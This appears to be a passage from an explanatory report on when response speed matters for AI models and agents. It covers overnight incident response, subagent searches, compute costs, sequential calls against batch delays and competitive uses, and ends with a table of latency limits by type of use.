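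### Delay when nobody is watching

Some delays cause harm even if no user is watching the agent, as in the earlier intensive-care example. When a website fails at night, the company loses money until someone fixes it. OpenAI's staff use Ultrafast during such incidents to read logs, trace the fault and help prepare a fix, though engineers remain responsible for deploying it.

Agents also wait for other agents. If a main agent makes 50 searches one after another and each takes a minute, it waits 50 minutes. If each takes five seconds, it waits about four. When Cognition gave its main coding agent a SWE-grep model as a helper, the agent completed the same number of test tasks in much less time. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5, its fastest model, for subagents as well as for products that need immediate answers.

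A slow agent also occupies a computer for longer. OpenAI charges $1.92 for 20 minutes on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, or nearly 10 cents a minute. This is a weaker reason for speed than a waiting programmer, but it still applies overnight, when no one is waiting.

Even an overnight agent needs its individual steps to finish fairly quickly, because each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a run needs 30 sequential calls to a model. If each call took the full 24 hours allowed for a batch, the run would last a month. With Google's flexible service, at 15 minutes a call, it would take seven and a half hours and be ready by morning. The batch discount is therefore useful mainly for large numbers of independent requests, and of little use to an agent working through a long task.

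Competition can make speed valuable even to patient people. A trading firm that reads a market signal after its rivals may find that prices have already moved, and one such business, Jane Street, was among the first to try Ultrafast. Research groups also compete on speed, but over longer periods. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, but the company expects Ultrafast to let them do several rounds in a working day. Faster chips would then turn a background job back into an interactive one.

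### Latency limits by type of use

The table groups uses by who or what a delay holds up. There are no usage figures for agent work broken down this way, so the last column is a judgement based on the products, prices and user accounts above.

| Use | What a delay holds up | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk processing and nightly checks | Little, if the results arrive by morning | Gone, and customers get a discount for waiting |
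| Well-defined coding and research tasks | The next step, if the user has no other work | Mostly gone |
| Casual chat | A user who may leave | Persists, as OpenAI's withdrawal of the router suggests |
| Exploration and design | The user's train of thought | Persists, but faster service is for sale |
| Voice | The conversation | Persists |
| Searches by subagents | The main agent | Persists within the run, even with no user present |
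| Incident response | The repair of a failing system | Persists, but faster service is for sale |
| Trading and competitive research | The next decision or experiment | A paid option, whose value depends on how fast rivals are |
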